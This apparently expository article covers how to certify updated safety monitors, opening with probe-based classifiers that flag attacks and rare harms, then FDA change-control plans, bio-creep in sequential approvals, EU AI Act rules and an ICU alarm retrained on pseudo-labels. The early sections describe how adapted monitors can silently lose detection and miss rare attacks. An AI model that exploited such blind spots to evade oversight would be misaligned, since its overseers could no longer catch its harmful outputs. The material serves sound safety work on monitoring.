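An update passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels, and in 87 when the test used as many labels as the dataset could supply. But the new probe detected more than the old one in only 44 of the 79. The test also compared estimates without requiring a confidence bound, and its estimates of detection had a standard error of three to seven points. If the standard error is five points, an update that has really lost ten points of detection has about a one in six chance of passing that part of the test.

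Misses and false alarms need separate limits because fine-tuning can reduce one while increasing the other. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier itself five times, which raised its detection rate by an average of 6.3 points, but four of the five versions exceeded the false-alarm limit. Adding a newly fitted probe brought all five within both limits on a larger test set.

The system bought labels only after an alarm. When the researchers introduced several categories in succession, two of them, material harm and fraud, triggered no alarm, so the system bought no labels for them. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they therefore could not confirm that those two were harmless. A team can avoid missing such cases by labelling a small random sample at regular intervals, whether or not an alarm sounds.

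### Harms too rare to certify

The worst harms are often the rarest, which is a serious objection to this approach. If a type of attack appears once in a million inputs, finding 59 examples by random sampling takes about 59 million labels. Sampling by the monitor's own score doesn't help if the monitor gives these attacks the same low scores as harmless inputs. A second model trained on different data may pick out some of them, but this isn't guaranteed.

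Testers can write their own examples instead. If the monitor catches all 59 examples drawn at random from a large staged collection, that supports a detection rate above 95% for that collection. It does not support the same claim about real attackers, who may try something the testers did not think of. An accurate certificate would list this category as untested on real cases, even if the overall detection rate is well above the required level.

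As a precaution that requires no new labels, the team can run the unadapted monitor alongside the adapted one and flag any case that either flags. The pair catches everything the unadapted monitor would have caught, so adaptation cannot make detection worse in any category, however rare. The false-alarm rate may rise, but to no more than the sum of the two monitors' rates. The pair can still miss an attack that the unadapted monitor fails to recognise in the new domain.

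## Medical AI devices whose updates are approved in advance

A certificate covers one version of a monitor, so after each update someone has to decide whether the new version still counts as the approved one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, used to avoid this problem by approving only "locked" algorithms. Each later update needed its own review, as Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) explain in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Now a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the updates it describes without applying again.

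Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The main guide to writing one is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA (2025) has reissued under the same title and lists as final. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, points out that FDA guidance creates no legal duties. But according to the 2024 edition, a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will generally have an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which it may not ship between states.

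### The three parts of a plan

Both editions divide the plan into the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain on new data from the same kind of patient, to support another make of scanner or to improve performance for one group of patients. The device must keep its intended use.
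2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks set in advance.
3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA illustrates advance approval of updates with hypothetical devices, including a safety monitor that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its detection rate within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the original detects 90% of cases and the margin is 2 percentage points, testing has to show that the new version detects more than 88%. A version that passes this test and significantly reduces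 false alarms can go into use without a new submission.

In a second scenario, the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the 2025 edition also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

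### Test data, reference labels and limits

In the 2024 edition, FDA recommends test data that developers cannot see while they build the model. The data should represent the intended patients and generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. If the manufacturer plans to reuse a test set, FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about that set.

The true labels come from what FDA calls the reference standard, the most suitable way of establishing each patient's true condition. When clinicians provide the labels, the manufacturer should state how many took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw and how it resolved disagreements. FDA also asks whether the standard differs from the one behind the original authorisation. In another invented example, a company's plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings,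 but the company has to use a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission. This rule helps protect safety intent by preventing a company from quietly changing what counts as a correct answer and then reporting that its model passed.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. The manufacturer should set acceptance criteria before the test and check that a gain in detection does not cause an unacceptable rise in false alarms. If the manufacturer cannot resolve a version's failure, it must record the failure and keep the old version in use. It may repeat the test if the cause is unrelated to the plan.

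FDA gives less attention to rollback. It asks whether the manufacturer will have "criteria and/or a plan" for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". This is one of many questions in an appendix, so FDA could presumably authorise an update plan that has no rollback rule.

### Automatic and local updates

A plan must state whether people will review each update or software will install it automatically. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, including continuous ones, but describes them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far the device may change and discuss the plan with FDA before submitting it.

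The plan must also state whether every device will get the same update. For local updates, the manufacturer should explain which conditions at a hospital justify a different version, and the labelling should describe the version that hospital has. In one scenario, the ventilator company improves its software for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. It validates the update by checking patient outcomes and harmful events against the limits in its protocol.

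The guidance does not rule out training without labels. FDA writes that manufacturers may use the reference standard for "training, tuning, testing, or all three", so a plan could in principle combine unsupervised adaptation with labelled tests.

### Ten updates that each pass

Suppose the manufacturer of an alarm for unstable patients may release an update if its detection rate is no more than 1 percentage point below the last version's. A sound statistical test will rarely pass a version that is a full point worse, but with enough data it will usually pass one that is half a point worse. Ten updates that are each half a point worse would lower the detection rate from 90% to 85%, so the alarm would miss 150 of every 1,000 unstable patients instead of 100. If each were a full point worse, it would miss 200.

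Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a series of new drugs can each be slightly worse than the drug before. Feng, Emerson and Simon use a stricter rule, under which a new version must also be better in at least one respect. But the decline can continue under this rule too. Suppose odd-numbered updates lose 1 point of detection and cut false alarms by half a point, while even-numbered updates gain half a point of detection and add 1 point of false alarms. Ignoring sampling error, every update passes:

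| Updates made | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

After two updates, the alarm is worse than the original on both measures. This can happen without the manufacturer intending it. Feng and colleagues mention companies that simplify a model to make it cheaper, or that repeatedly fit it too closely to their training data.

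Comparing each version only with the original does not solve the problem either. If updates raise detection from 70% to 80%, the next version could fall to 69% and still pass. FDA's double comparison would block that drop and reject the second update in the table, but it allows gains to disappear slowly. If one update raised detection from 90% to 95%, the next five could each lose a point and pass, because each would be close to the version before it and no worse than the original.

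The starting point for comparison can also change. One route to the US market, called 510(k), requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By law, the comparison must use the version of that device from before any changes under a pre-approved plan. But once FDA has cleared a modified version in a later submission, other devices can be compared with that version. If it is slightly worse than the original, later devices may have a lower standard to meet.

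### Two remedies and the delays they cause

Feng and colleagues propose two approval policies that limit such mistakes. The first controls the bad approval count, the expected number of approved versions that are unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. Each proposed version must pass a test against every earlier approved version, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. A version can wait for a set time while more data arrive.

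The policy also limits the total risk from many tests. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps could not exceed 0.2. Each proposal uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window. If a company proposes a version at every step and divides the allowance equally, each test can carry a risk of bad approval of just over 1%, instead of the usual 5%. Approving a good update with the same probability then takes about 50% more cases.

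The second policy gives back some of the allowance early when a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so a company that keeps improving its model can get updates approved sooner. Ordinary approvals don't restore any of the allowance, because otherwise a company could increase it by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

Feng and colleagues compared these policies with simpler ones in simulations, using a 5-point margin. In the first simulation, the proposed models slowly got worse. In the second, they improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the last two, companies retrained on growing amounts of data or made large improvements at every step. The table gives detection rates in percent.

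| Approval policy | Worsening models, final | Alternating models, final | Growing data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
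| Limit bad approvals, reward improvement | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

When models were getting worse, comparing each new version only with the last one led to a loss of more than 7 points, even though every version had passed its test. False alarms also rose, from 21.3% to 28.1%. Unlike either simple comparison, the two remedies did well in both of the first two simulations.

The last two columns show the drawback of the remedies. With growing data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a detection rate of about 95% or 96%, but the remedies took longer to get there. Out of 1,000 unsafe cases spread evenly over the period, the remedies would have missed about 15 more than the policy of comparing with the last version, and 97 more than the policy of approving everything. Approving everything worked well only because the proposed models were improving.

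All of this assumes the patients stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated models that were worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain times. In that simulation, the first remedy approved bad updates and ended with a detection rate of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the unchanged model. Averaged over the whole run, the difference was smaller (68.7% against 71.2%). This is a serious limitation when an alarm moves to a new hospital, because old test results may be a poor guide to how well it works on the new patients. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that still control errors when the data change.

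Even if the patient population stays the same, no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without considerably slowing good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to planned changes. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by an outside body. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things.

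A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider fixed at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. The Act does not set out a testing protocol as detailed as FDA's.

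Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must take measures against any loops that remain.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. For the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as biometric systems, the duties start on 2 December 2027. The Act's duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies. Pearce, a lawyer, notes that the delay to high-risk systems did not cover the Act's transparency duties or its rules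 for general-purpose AI.

Devices already on sale have a further grace period. A company that has sold at least one unit of a model before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council do not say in the regulation's explanatory text whether retraining at one hospital counts as such a change, so an update for a single site might bring the device under the full rules.

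The duties may also change before they take effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a different list in the Act. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, reproduces the text in its suggested amendments. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products on that list, and Articles 15 and 43 do not. Separate laws for those products are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements eventually. The July regulation moved machinery to this list but left medical devices where they were. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws give enough protection to replace some of the Act's duties.

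### An alarm retrained at a new hospital

Suppose a company sells an intensive-care alarm like the one in the FDA's example, with an authorised plan for retraining on labelled data. It installs the alarm at a hospital that has different equipment and sicker patients. Nobody there has labelled any records, so the company retrains the model on pseudo-labels that the model itself generated for 20,000 patient stays. Afterwards, the alarm sounds for the same share of patients as before, the model is more confident, and its features match those from the old hospital.

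None of these results shows whether the alarm still detects instability. The unchanged alarm rate is even a reason for concern, because sicker patients should probably set off more alarms. This is what the company has and what it lacks:

| Question | Evidence the company has | Evidence it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the regulator approve this kind of update? | A plan for retraining on labelled data | A plan that covers pseudo-labels and updates for one hospital |
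| Does the alarm detect unstable patients here? | Alarm rate and confidence | Labelled stays from this hospital that the developers have not seen |
| Is it worse than earlier versions? | Test results from the old hospital | Tests of the original, previous and new versions on the same local cases |
| Do the labels follow the original definition? | The original instructions for clinicians | Local labels made under those instructions |
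| Do alarms affect later training data? | A log of alarms | A record of how staff responded, and a way to account for it |
| When should the hospital return to the old version? | A saved copy | Limits that trigger rollback, and evidence that the old version is safe here |

In the United States, the company would probably need a new submission, because its plan did not cover this method. An authorised plan that covered label-free retraining would remove the need for a new submission, but the company would still need labelled tests. In the EU, the company would currently have to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation. From August 2028, it could also need a new conformity assessment if the AI Act's rules still cover medical devices. If the hospital did the retraining itself and substantially modified the system, it could take on the provider's duties under the Act.

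The fifth question in the table is the hardest to answer with ordinary hospital records. Suppose 100 patients are about to become unstable, and the alarm sounds for 90 of them. Staff treat 60 of those 90 in time, so these patients' records show no instability. Someone who labels the records by outcome will find only 40 unstable patients, 30 of whom set off the alarm. The measured detection rate is 75% instead of 90%, and 60 correct alarms look false. If the company retrains on these labels, the model will learn to ignore the warning signs that allowed staff to help.

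Feng and colleagues raise a similar problem with a blood test for cancer. The result changes what doctors and patients do, so the true outcome may be impossible to measure. For the alarm, one solution is to run the new version silently at first, so that staff cannot react to it, while clinicians label a random sample of stays. The old alarm, or ordinary care if there is no old alarm, will still prevent some cases of instability, so the clinicians need to judge each patient's condition at the time the new alarm would have sounded, not just what happened afterwards.
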